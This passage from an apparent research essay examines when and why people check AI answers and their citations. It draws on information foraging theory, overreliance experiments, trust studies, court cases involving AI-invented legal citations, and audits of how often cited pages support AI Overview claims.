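So far we have valued a minute at a fixed 50 cents. But its value depends on what else the person could do with it, and AI changes that too. Information foraging theory helps explain how. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applies biologists' models of how animals look for food to people looking for information.

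Food often comes in patches, such as a berry bush, and so does information, in the form of a website, a database or a list of search results. A forager spends some time getting to a patch and some time feeding there. The rate of gain is

R = G / (time between patches + time within patches)

where G is the total value gained. Most patches yield less the longer the forager stays, because the easy berries go first. The marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976, gives the best moment to leave. It comes when the rate of gain in the patch has fallen to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel. A forager should therefore stay longer where patches are far apart, and leave sooner where the surroundings are rich.

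Pirolli and Card's main example was Scatter/Gather, a program that sorted a large collection of documents into clusters and displayed the titles in each. They calculated that putting the most relevant titles first would let people collect documents faster, and that people should then spend less time in each cluster. Their timings came from only four people, including the two of them, so the paper illustrates the theory rather than testing it.

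An AI answer is a rich patch that takes almost no time to reach. Suppose that before chatbots, someone needed a minute to find a good web page and two minutes to read it, and learned six useful things, or two a minute. A chatbot replies in 15 seconds with 12 claims that take another 45 seconds to read, which raises the rate to 12 a minute. Opening a source takes 45 seconds and yields two useful things, or about 2.7 a minute. That rate used to be above average and is now far below it, although the source and the time it takes to read haven't changed.

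The effect on the analyst's decision is similar. The 45-second check prevents a loss of $1.70, or about $2.27 for each minute of checking. If AI tools make the analyst so productive that a minute of other work is worth $2.50, the check is no longer worth making, even if the model still errs 5% of the time. Faster AI therefore raises the opportunity cost of a check even when the check takes no longer, which is foraging theory's most useful addition to the rule.

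Under the theory, a forager should also rank types of item by gain per minute of handling and ignore any type that would lower the average rate of gain, however often it turns up. Pirolli and Card give the example of junk mail, which isn't worth reading whether one letter arrives or 20. If readers treat citations the same way, adding more links to an answer won't make them open any unless the links are also quicker to use or more valuable.

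People can't know what a source contains before they open it, so they guess from cues known as information scent. Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, made scent one of the three parts of their theory, alongside patches and the choice of items. Scent works well for finding a page about the Artemis II mission but badly for checking whether an answer about the mission is wrong, because a page that contradicts the answer usually has much the same title as one that supports it.

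People may also be unable to judge these rates. Eliassen (2009) objects that Charnov's theorem assumes foragers know the average rate in their habitat, which they may have no way of measuring. Judging is harder for a chatbot user than for a bird, because the bird knows whether it has eaten, while a wrong claim feels like a gain to the user until something goes wrong.

Pirolli and Card didn't assume that people work out the best rate. They thought it more realistic that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, and added that this often comes close to the best choice for someone with limited time and information. It may not with AI answers, because a wrong answer can seem just as good as a right one. Under the rule, a tenfold increase in the loss encourages checking as much as a tenfold cut in the cost. The principle of least effort holds that people tend to take the easiest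 route to information even when they know of a better one. If that is closer to the truth, the cut in cost should encourage checking more than the increase in loss. Experiments that vary both can show which is right.

### Does "information farming" add anything?

Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) argue in *Information Farming* that foraging no longer describes how people use generative AI. A forager takes what is already there, while a farmer plants a prompt, grows the answer with follow-up questions, prunes what is irrelevant and weeds out errors. A good prompt can be reused as seed for the next crop. The paper is conceptual and reports no new data.

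The metaphor mostly gives new names to familiar ideas about the cost of checking. In Azzopardi and Roegiest's example of weeding, a user tells the chatbot that its formula for Bradford's law, a pattern in how articles are spread across journals, is wrong. That user already knows the right formula, but anyone else would have to look it up, which is a source check with the usual cost. Azzopardi and Roegiest acknowledge this problem, saying that weeding probably costs much more than pruning because the user has to find the weeds first. The idea that people change their surroundings as well as search them is not new either. Pirolli and Card compared information filtering to a spider's web in 1995, and their 1999 theory included the time people spend enriching a patch.

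The farming idea is more helpful when a claim is reused. If the analyst puts a claim into ten documents, and an error would cost $40 in each, L is $400 and the break-even time rises from 3.4 minutes to 34. The 25-minute check, which wasn't worth doing for one document, is now worthwhile. The rule can be applied to this case, but someone who thinks about one answer at a time could easily miss it. Reusing a prompt doesn't save time in the same way, because the chatbot may produce different claims each time, and those will need their own checks.

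Azzopardi and Roegiest also describe "fertilizing", which means giving the AI system documents to work from. A person who supplies a report they have already read knows roughly where to find each passage and how much to trust it. Checking therefore takes less effort and is more likely to reveal an error.

### Acting on a wrong estimate

The rule tells people what to do if they know q and s, but they have to guess both.

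Guessing too low a value for q, and so trusting the AI too much, is worse than guessing too high. In Lijo's model, someone whose guess is ten times too low saves time on checking but loses more through undetected errors. With the analyst's figures and the 5% model, the net loss is equivalent to about 2 minutes 40 seconds of work per claim. Someone whose guess is ten times too high wastes only about 33 seconds per claim on unnecessary checking. So a person who is unsure of q should err on the side of checking.

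Lijo tested the effect of overtrust on an AI reviewer, not on people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs, each with nine figures that it could look up in company filings. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 10 hours lost. In one set, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When he told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. It corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked it up, so the errors that got through were all in figures it hadn't checked. People probably follow such arithmetic less strictly, but they can also check too little if they underestimate the error rate.

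Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, show how misjudging q can make output fall as an AI system improves. In their model, a worker divides limited effort among projects with help from the system. If the worker judges the system correctly, total output rises as it improves. If the worker overrates it, effort can fall so fast that total output falls too, at least for a while. If the worker underrates it, output still rises, but more slowly. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how common overrating is.

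People could estimate q from experience, but only if they check. Someone who accepts every claim sees no errors and may conclude that there aren't any. To be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below the analyst's break-even rate of 1.1%, one would have to check about 270 claims and find them all right. That takes nearly three and a half hours at 45 seconds each, and longer if checks miss some errors. A model that errs exactly 1% of the time is below break-even, but it would have only about a 7% chance of getting through 270 claims without a mistake. Each check also helps show how much to trust the next answer, a benefit the rule leaves out.

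Estimating s is even harder, because people don't notice the errors they miss. Huang and colleagues estimated a similar detection rate for one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. They inferred from 38 cases that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The value of s may also change as models improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors. If that applies to source checks, s falls along with q, and checking stops being worthwhile sooner than the analyst's figures suggest.

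The claims that are most likely to be wrong may also be the hardest to check. If so, using an average value of s overstates the benefit of checking. Suppose half the claims are technical, with a 9% chance of being wrong and a 30% chance that a check reveals the error, and the other half are plain, with chances of 1% and 95%. Multiplying the average q by the average s gives a prevented loss of $1.25 per check, but the true average is 73 cents. If s were unrelated to q, the analyst could use the average with little harm.

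The analyst may not know c in advance either, but can often find out quickly by opening the source. Suppose that half of the sources take 45 seconds to check and the other half 25 minutes. Checking every source costs an average of $6.44 per claim, far more than the $1.70 it saves. But spending ten seconds to open each source and continuing only if it is short costs about 27 cents per claim and prevents an average loss of 85 cents.

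## How to find out what stops people from checking

People sometimes skip checks that would be worth doing, for four likely reasons. The check may take more time or effort than they are willing to spend. They may trust the AI more than its error rate justifies. They may have little to lose from a wrong claim, even if others have a lot to lose. Or they may lack the skill to find the right passage and tell whether it supports the claim. Each cause needs its own remedy. A better display of sources won't help people who never doubt the answer, and people who already doubt it but can't get past a paywall need something other than a warning.

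All four causes have the same visible result: someone accepts a wrong claim. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change one at a time and see whether people behave differently.

### Five maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of effort and stakes this way in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They asked 731 people on Prolific to solve mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was reachable. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The main measure was the overreliance rate, which is how often people accepted the AI's suggestion when it was wrong.

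The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. Half the participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the highlighted route would make no difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), which people can easily solve alone. They expected it to reduce overreliance in medium mazes (25 by 25) and large ones (50 by 50), where following a line is much easier than searching for a path.

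Vasconcelos and colleagues correctly predicted the results for the small and large mazes, but not for the medium ones. There, the estimated difference was in the expected direction but too uncertain to rule out no effect. They suggest that the medium mazes weren't hard enough, which may be true, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result. If the theory can't be used to predict how hard a task has to be, it is difficult to prove wrong.

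The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which contain the same information but take more effort to follow. People accepted more wrong exits with the written directions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. The comparison between the two formats is weaker than a proper experiment, because the highlighted-route group came from the first study and the researchers recruited the written-directions group later.

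The third study made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, and for 15 participants the rest of the route then turned blue. None of them accepted a wrong exit. That is only about 45 decisions, but it suggests that people reject an answer when they can see that it is wrong. In practice, though, software that could mark its own mistakes would already have done the check. Even the ordinary highlighted routes were idealised, because every wrong one went through a wall. AI answers with citations rarely contain such a visible sign of error. The false claim about Artemis II, for example, was linked to a legitimate page about the mission.

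In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher, and also when they could see the highlighted route. These results help answer whether making a check easier does more than raising the stakes. On the scale of the study's statistical models, the effect of the highlighted route was 2.47 and the effect of the bonus was 0.93. The bonus rose fifty-fold, and a highlighted route probably doesn't make checking fifty times faster, so the result fits the principle of least effort. The comparison is rough because the route also makes a check more likely to succeed.

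The fifth study measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation, and the offer changed until the two options seemed about equally good. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (roughly 2 cents) for a highlighted route than for written directions. They also valued the highlighted route more in medium mazes than in small ones, even though the first study had found no clear fall in overreliance in medium mazes. So people may like a tool that doesn't help them catch many more errors.

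These experiments are good evidence that effort and reward affect overreliance, but they can't show that trust is unimportant, because Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept trust from varying much. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", gave no accuracy figures and avoided anything that made the AI seem human. They also recorded only which exit people chose, so someone who tried to check a large maze and got lost looks the same in the data as someone who didn't try. The results therefore don't fully separate the effect of effort from the effect of skill.

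### When an explanation makes an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Highlighting a route through a maze helps because finding a route is slow but confirming one is quick. An account of how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't help people verify it.

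One of their examples is an AI that wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights its enthusiastic opening. The review ends by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it to find the mistake. By contrast, a highlighted sentence saying that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm settles where he was born, if the reader trusts the source.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain, and three showed it even when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves, using studies whose results were already public. The tasks also differ in other ways. Many of the 24 involved predictions, such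 as whether a defendant would reoffend, which nobody could have verified at the time. The maze study is one of the five, so it isn't independent support for the argument.

Some explanations allow only a partial check. If an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may still lead to the same exit. Similarly, if a cited passage doesn't support a claim, another page still might. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze in which the AI has to name the exit with the shortest route. Showing the route to that exit wouldn't help much, because the person would also need to see the routes to the other exits. Citations have the same problem with words like "first", "largest" and "only". One passage can confirm that a company opened a factory in 2019, but not that it was the company's first.

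The reader must also know enough to recognise a correct answer, and must want to check. An explanation that is easy to verify reduces the effort of checking, but it doesn't make anyone doubt the answer.

### Trust and first impressions

Other researchers think that people often accept an answer without considering whether to check it. Dual-process theory distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People may accept a fluent answer intuitively and never start to deliberate. A related idea is anchoring, in which the first answer people see biases their later judgment towards it. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality. But in the maze study, written directions didn't increase overreliance compared with no explanation.

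If fast thinking is the problem, making people stop and think should help. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with measures such as a delay before the AI's explanation appeared. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these measures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, and people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. In a later experiment with 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

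These results don't settle which account is right. A forced delay may start slow thinking, or it may only remove the time saved by accepting the answer at once, which is the cost account's explanation.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied trust when checking was easy. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

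At least once during the task, 87% of people messaged the chatbot or opened another page to check an answer. That figure includes people who only questioned the same chatbot again; about 72% opened an outside page. Habits varied widely, with 82 people visiting ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit such pages. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked.

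The number of ordinary pages people visited didn't predict whether they answered correctly either. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that a single page agreeing with the chatbot was often enough for them. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which has the most but is a French territory, not a country, so a reader could easily find a page that seemed to confirm it. This was partly deliberate, because the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results. Only 1% of the ordinary pages people visited were links supplied by the chatbot, so very few of these visits were source checks.

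The study also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and began with "Amazing question!" People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often, but they didn't check less, and their accuracy wasn't significantly lower. The study made many comparisons, so the one significant result could be due to chance. People who knew more about chatbots checked no more often than others, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

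Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, which makes the link between trust and checking less certain. People who had checked and found errors may have trusted chatbots less as a result. The relationship may not be linear either, since in Reeves's survey both complete trust and complete distrust made people feel that clicking was unnecessary. Yazan and colleagues' study could hardly have found an effect of the cost of checking, because every question had the same search button. The maze study varied cost but kept trust steady, so neither study shows whether trust or cost matters more.

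People reasonably assume that a chatbot belonging to an airline, a hospital or an employer speaks for the organisation, so it is harder to call their trust in it misplaced. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found little research on such systems, so they reviewed 18 studies from similar settings. All 18 examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether people verified its answers, and only two examined whether they were sceptical in the first place. Most of this research therefore can't show at which step people went wrong.

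The review casts doubt on general warnings. In one trial, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning lowered people's general trust in AI without reducing the influence of specific false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better, and helped them detect errors in three kinds of task.

Organisations can't rely on customers to check AI claims for them. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information its chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

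### People for whom checking costs more

If people skip checking because it takes time and effort, those for whom it takes more should check less. In *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 blind people who used AI tools for help with computer problems. A screen reader reads a page aloud in order, so its user can't glance at the page to check for something. When a chatbot invents a menu option, a sighted person may notice within seconds that it is missing, but a blind person may have to spend minutes going through the whole menu to be sure.

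Earlier research that Kodandaram and colleagues cite found that blind people took an average of 106 seconds to go through search results, compared with about 36 for sighted people. If every check took about three times as long, the error rate at which the analyst in the previous section should start checking would rise from 1.1% to about 3.2%. A blind analyst who skipped more checks than a sighted colleague could therefore be following the same rule.

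The people in the interviews described testing instructions one at a time, and nine limited their use of AI tools after bad experiences. One refused to follow advice to reset a device because restoring the accessibility settings would be so much work. When answers are hard to check, people can therefore reject or avoid them rather than simply accept more of them, and a measure of overreliance would miss this.

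A poor internet connection also makes checking slower and more expensive. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, and 84.6% said they cross-checked AI answers. The figure was 80.7% among people who reported slow loading or a need for a stronger signal, and 87.2% among the rest. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the survey was too small to rule out a gap as large as 14 percentage points. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and professional networks, so the sample probably also missed the people with the worst connections. About 95% of respondents were under 35, and 85% had been to college or university.

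The 84.6% is consistent with the much lower click rates in browsing logs because it includes everyone who named an outside source they used for checking, however rarely they used it. People who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources were more likely to say they checked (91.5% against 80.8%), which suggests that whether people check depends on doubt as well as effort.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

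The cost of checking does not easily explain why some lawyers fail to check AI citations, because looking up a court case costs little and filing an invented one can lead to a fine or disciplinary action. Suppose a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, a lookup takes two minutes, and an invented case leads to a $2,500 fine. The lookup costs $10 and almost always reveals whether the case is invented, so it is worth doing if more than about 0.4% of the citations are invented. Even if courts notice only one invented case in ten, the threshold is only 4%.

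Yet such cases have become common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and 712 by late December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Blanchard and colleagues cite a total of 1,434 for mid-May 2026. The latest exact figure, from the software vendor Vaquill, is 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The database therefore grew by about five cases a day over those five months.

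These numbers are weak evidence of how often lawyers fail to check. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They may not know how to look up a case, so lack of skill is a likely reason they don't check. Nobody knows how many filings contained AI-generated citations that a lawyer checked and corrected. A court also may not have established that AI was involved. For example, Charlotin lists the AI tool in one British case only as "Implied". A separate British count, described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

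Courts rarely find out why a lawyer didn't check a citation. They ask whether the lawyer met a duty to verify, and Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat invented citations as professional failures rather than excusable software errors. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes a Nebraska Supreme Court decision of 4 December 2026 about a brief that cited two non-existent cases. The lawyer admitted checking too little but couldn't explain where the cases came from, and denied using generative AI to write that section. The court referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel without deciding how the citations got into the brief.

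In England, a senior prosecutor cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a post on the blog The Cedar Lounge Revolution, quotes a *Guardian* report that two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". That shows other lawyers what the judges thought of the explanation, but not what would have led the prosecutor to look up the case.

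Some lawyers who don't check AI output probably know the risk. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers over cases invented by ChatGPT, and the story spread widely. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that quotations in his filing didn't exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

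He could hardly still have trusted those quotations. The cases were real, so a quick lookup would have found them, but correcting the argument meant opening the decisions and reading them. That effort is a plausible explanation here, though not the only possible one. It is a much weaker explanation for a wholly invented case, which a two-minute lookup would expose. A lawyer who skips that lookup probably believes that the tool doesn't invent cases, that nobody will notice, or that a colleague has already checked.

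UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which products built for legal research gave false or misleading answers 17% to 33% of the time. Some lawyers had good reason to expect reliable citations from products designed for this purpose, but anyone who assumed at the time that errors were too rare to matter was badly wrong. The products have since changed.

### Telling the causes apart

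The most useful clue is what makes the same person check on one occasion and not on another.

| Likely cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | People check short, open sources but skip long or paywalled ones | Put the passage beside the claim and pay for access |
| Misplaced trust | The same people skip even the easiest checks, whatever is at stake | Show them how often the AI is wrong on their own kind of work |
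| Low stakes | People check when an error would hurt them, but not when it would hurt a client | Reward error detection or make them share the loss; if an error would hurt nobody, leave it |
| Lack of skill | People open the right page and still accept the wrong claim | Train them or give the claim to a specialist |
| Anchoring | People open several pages but stop at the first that agrees | Ask for their own answer first, or for evidence against the AI's |

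Someone who never checks may trust the AI completely or may find even a short check too much trouble. A team can find out which reason applies by trying a remedy on a randomly chosen half of its members. If they start checking when the passage appears beside the claim, the effort of checking was at least part of the problem. If they check more after seeing the AI's real error rate, they had probably trusted it too much.

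Planted errors can separate skill from the other causes. Suppose one team opens the source for 30% of the planted errors and notices 80% of those it checks, while another team opens the source for 80% and notices 30% of those it checks. Both teams detect 24% of the errors. Easier access could raise the first team's detection rate to about 80%, if the people who now skip the check are as good at it as those who don't. It could raise the second team's rate to 30% at most, so that team needs training instead.

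When a check takes little effort but people forget it or assume it is unnecessary, an organisation can make it compulsory or automatic. One US state changed its court rules in 2026 to make filers verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library reports. Software can confirm that the cases exist by looking up each one before a brief is filed. This would have caught the two invented cases in Nebraska, but not the inaccurate account of real cases that Brinsa describes, because somebody had to read those cases to find the error.

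## What citations do for readers who never open them

Most people don't open the sources cited in an AI answer, but the links can still affect what they believe. A link beside a claim suggests that evidence exists and that anyone who doubts the claim could check it. Readers of a court filing or a scientific paper have fairly good reason to trust a citation without opening it, because an author who misreports a source may have to answer to a judge, a reviewer or a rival. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader and no such critics, so its citations deserve less trust even when they look the same.

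### Trust with and without citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured this reassurance with 303 people on Prolific. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer, which was up to three sentences long, from 1 to 10. Answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The researchers found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, they replaced these with web addresses found for other participants' questions.

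Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation accounted for most of the increase. After adjusting for age, education, politics and other traits, Ding and colleagues estimate that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and that the gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the remaining gain of about 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

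The penalty for random citations is also doubtful. Each citation appeared as a small number, and its web address showed only when someone hovered over it with the mouse. Participants who didn't hover saw the same thing whether the citations were valid or random. They hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). When the address was random, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, less than a point below the other cited answers, and they didn't rate later answers any lower. Hovering can therefore explain less than 0.1 of the 0.27-point penalty. The rest probably reflects chance differences between the people in the two groups. The analysis understated these differences by treating one person's ten ratings as if they came from ten people.

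Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from an early version of Google's AI Overviews to nine set questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Because the experiment also tested other features, only 785 people saw links, and 814 read the same answers with nothing added. Links slightly raised both trust, by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, and willingness to share the answer with a friend, by 0.12.

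For three of the answers each person saw, Li and Aral replaced one good link with a faulty one, usually a broken link and sometimes one to an irrelevant page. This made no detectable difference to trust, although their data can't rule out a drop of about 0.05, half of what the links had added. Participants could open the links, but most probably never reached the faulty one. People shown links clicked only about 0.3 more times per answer than people shown none, and an answer could have several links. The result is therefore stronger evidence that readers don't find bad links than that they would tolerate the ones they found.

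Links also increased trust in an answer that was wrong before the researchers changed anything. The answer, Google's summary of how governments fight inflation, included tax cuts and higher spending, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation.

### An experiment in which sources helped

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Every question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time, though participants didn't know that. Half of the responses included three real, relevant sources, and half included a paragraph of explanation.

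When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time without sources and 68.2% with them. When it explained its wrong answer, sources lowered agreement from 82.8% to 76.9%. Sources also made people somewhat more likely to accept Theta's right answers.

Participants opened a source for 26% of the responses that had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they left the sources closed and 19.5% if there were none. Some of the benefit of opening a source may come from differences between people who open sources and people who don't. Among those who opened one, 63% still gave Theta's wrong answer.

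By a rough calculation, a little over half of the improvement came from responses whose sources people opened. The rest came from responses whose sources they didn't open, which is puzzling if unopened sources only reassure readers. The full web addresses were visible, so people may have got hints about the answer from some of them, or the difference may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues also found the kind of reassurance measured in the other two experiments. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, even though they agreed with it less often. Researchers who had collected only those ratings might have concluded that sources make people more credulous.

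| | Ding and colleagues | Li and Aral | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate answers to one's own questions | Rate answers to set questions | Choose the right answer |
| Sources | Valid or random | Valid, or one faulty among them | Real and relevant |
| Recorded check | Hovering to see the address | No separate count of link clicks | Opening the page |
| How often | 9.8% of cited answers | At most about one extra click per three answers | 26% of responses with sources |
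| Effect of sources | Trust up 0.39 on a 10-point scale | Trust up 0.09 on a 7-point scale | Agreement with wrong answers down 6 to 10 percentage points |

The task probably explains much of the difference. Theta's users had to answer a question correctly, and the researchers had asked them not to search the web, so the sources were their best way to find the answer. The questions were also hard, since fewer than half of the people in a pilot study knew the answers. Someone rating a summary of the gun control debate has less reason to open a link and no particular answer to look for.

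The benefit also depends on people opening the sources, which they do far less often outside the laboratory. For Theta's wrong answers, accuracy was 17.5 percentage points higher when people opened a source than when they had no sources. If people open a source for a quarter of the answers, that adds about four points to overall accuracy on wrong answers. If they open one for 1% of the answers, which is closer to the rate for AI Overviews, it adds less than 0.2 points, while every reader still sees the reassuring links.

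### Whether doubt comes before the check

Ding and colleagues found that people who hovered over a citation tended to trust the answer less. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them. On this account, people look at the citation because they already doubt the answer. But participants could hover before they rated their trust, so a strange address could also have caused the doubt. A poor answer might also separately cause both the check and the low rating.

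Li and Aral report that people who trusted the answer more also clicked more, which looks like the opposite pattern. However, they counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating scales, and most of the people in that analysis had no links to open.

The Theta experiment suggests that doubt leads people to open sources and that reading the sources can also make them doubt. People who opened a source rated Theta's response as less well justified than people who didn't, by 0.25 points when Theta was right and 0.79 points when it was wrong. Participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones without sources, so doubt they had before clicking should have produced a similar gap in both cases. The larger gap for wrong answers probably comes from what people read after clicking. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, one participant accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle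 about grains of rice on a Go board, then opened the sources and discovered that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

If doubt prompts many checks, links may make readers less likely to click, because seeing a link reassures them. None of the three experiments tested this directly.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

Whether readers are right to feel reassured depends on what they would find if they opened the link. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* presented an early test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

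The tools were bad at declining when they couldn't answer accurately. They made up links and cited copies of articles on other websites, and the paid versions gave more answers that were confident but wrong than the free ones did. Companies have since replaced these systems. The task also differed from most uses of citations, where a copy of an article can support a claim just as well as the original.

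In the largest recent audit, Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026 and found that 11.0% lacked support in the linked pages. They couldn't read the social media and video pages that some Overviews linked to. If those pages supported every claim they possibly could, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. But a reader usually sees a whole answer, and only 42% of the Overviews had support for every claim.

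Other audits found weaker support. Oumi, which makes software for checking AI text, tested Overviews on short factual questions in early 2026 and found that the cited sources supported 67% of 4,876 claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. One Overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not on any of the cited pages.

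Health as a topic can't explain the low figure. It had the highest support rate in the spring audit, 94.8%, though from only 74 Overviews. The September questions were harder, often describing a patient's situation in several sentences. The methods also differed. Xu and colleagues split sentences into single claims and accepted support from any page linked in the Overview, while Agnoli and colleagues judged longer statements against the pages cited for them. If a sentence contains three claims, each with an independent 89% chance of support, the chance that all three are supported is only about 70%. Agnoli and colleagues' software was also stricter than human judges, and correcting for this raised their estimate from 47.1% to 56.7%.

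For a simple search on a popular topic, a reader can expect the linked pages to support roughly nine claims in ten. For a long medical question, the reader can't safely count on full support for much more than half of the cited sentences.

Whether a source supported a claim was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. In Oumi's published breakdown, about 94% of supported claims came from Overviews that answered the question correctly, compared with about 88% of unsupported claims. A reader who opened the source and found support would therefore have had only slightly more reason to believe the answer. In the health audit, support and accuracy had no detectable relationship.

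Answers can become more accurate while their citations become less likely to support them. According to Search Engine Land, Google's AI Overviews answered 85% of the test questions correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. Over the same period, The Decoder reports, the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

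A missing citation may not indicate much about an answer's quality either. In the Theta experiment, 29 people said they had gone against the AI's answer because it gave no sources. Yet the health Overviews without sources scored about the same on doctors' criteria for accuracy and completeness as those with sources (40.4% of the available points versus 39.2%). Google left out sources more often on high-risk questions, where a bad answer could do more harm, than on low-risk ones (17.6% of Overviews versus 6.4%).

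### Which failures a quick look exposes

Citations can fail in several ways, and some take much longer to discover than others.

| Failure | What it takes to expose it |
|---|---|
| The page doesn't exist | Click the link, or have software try it |
| The page is about something else | Read the title and the first few lines |
| The page supports only part of the claim | Find the passage and compare the details |
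| The page is on the right subject but never makes the claim | Read all of it, and any other pages cited |
| The cited pages disagree | Find the relevant passage in at least two of them |

Citations to invented pages are now rare. Readers can spot an irrelevant page in a few seconds, sometimes from the address alone.

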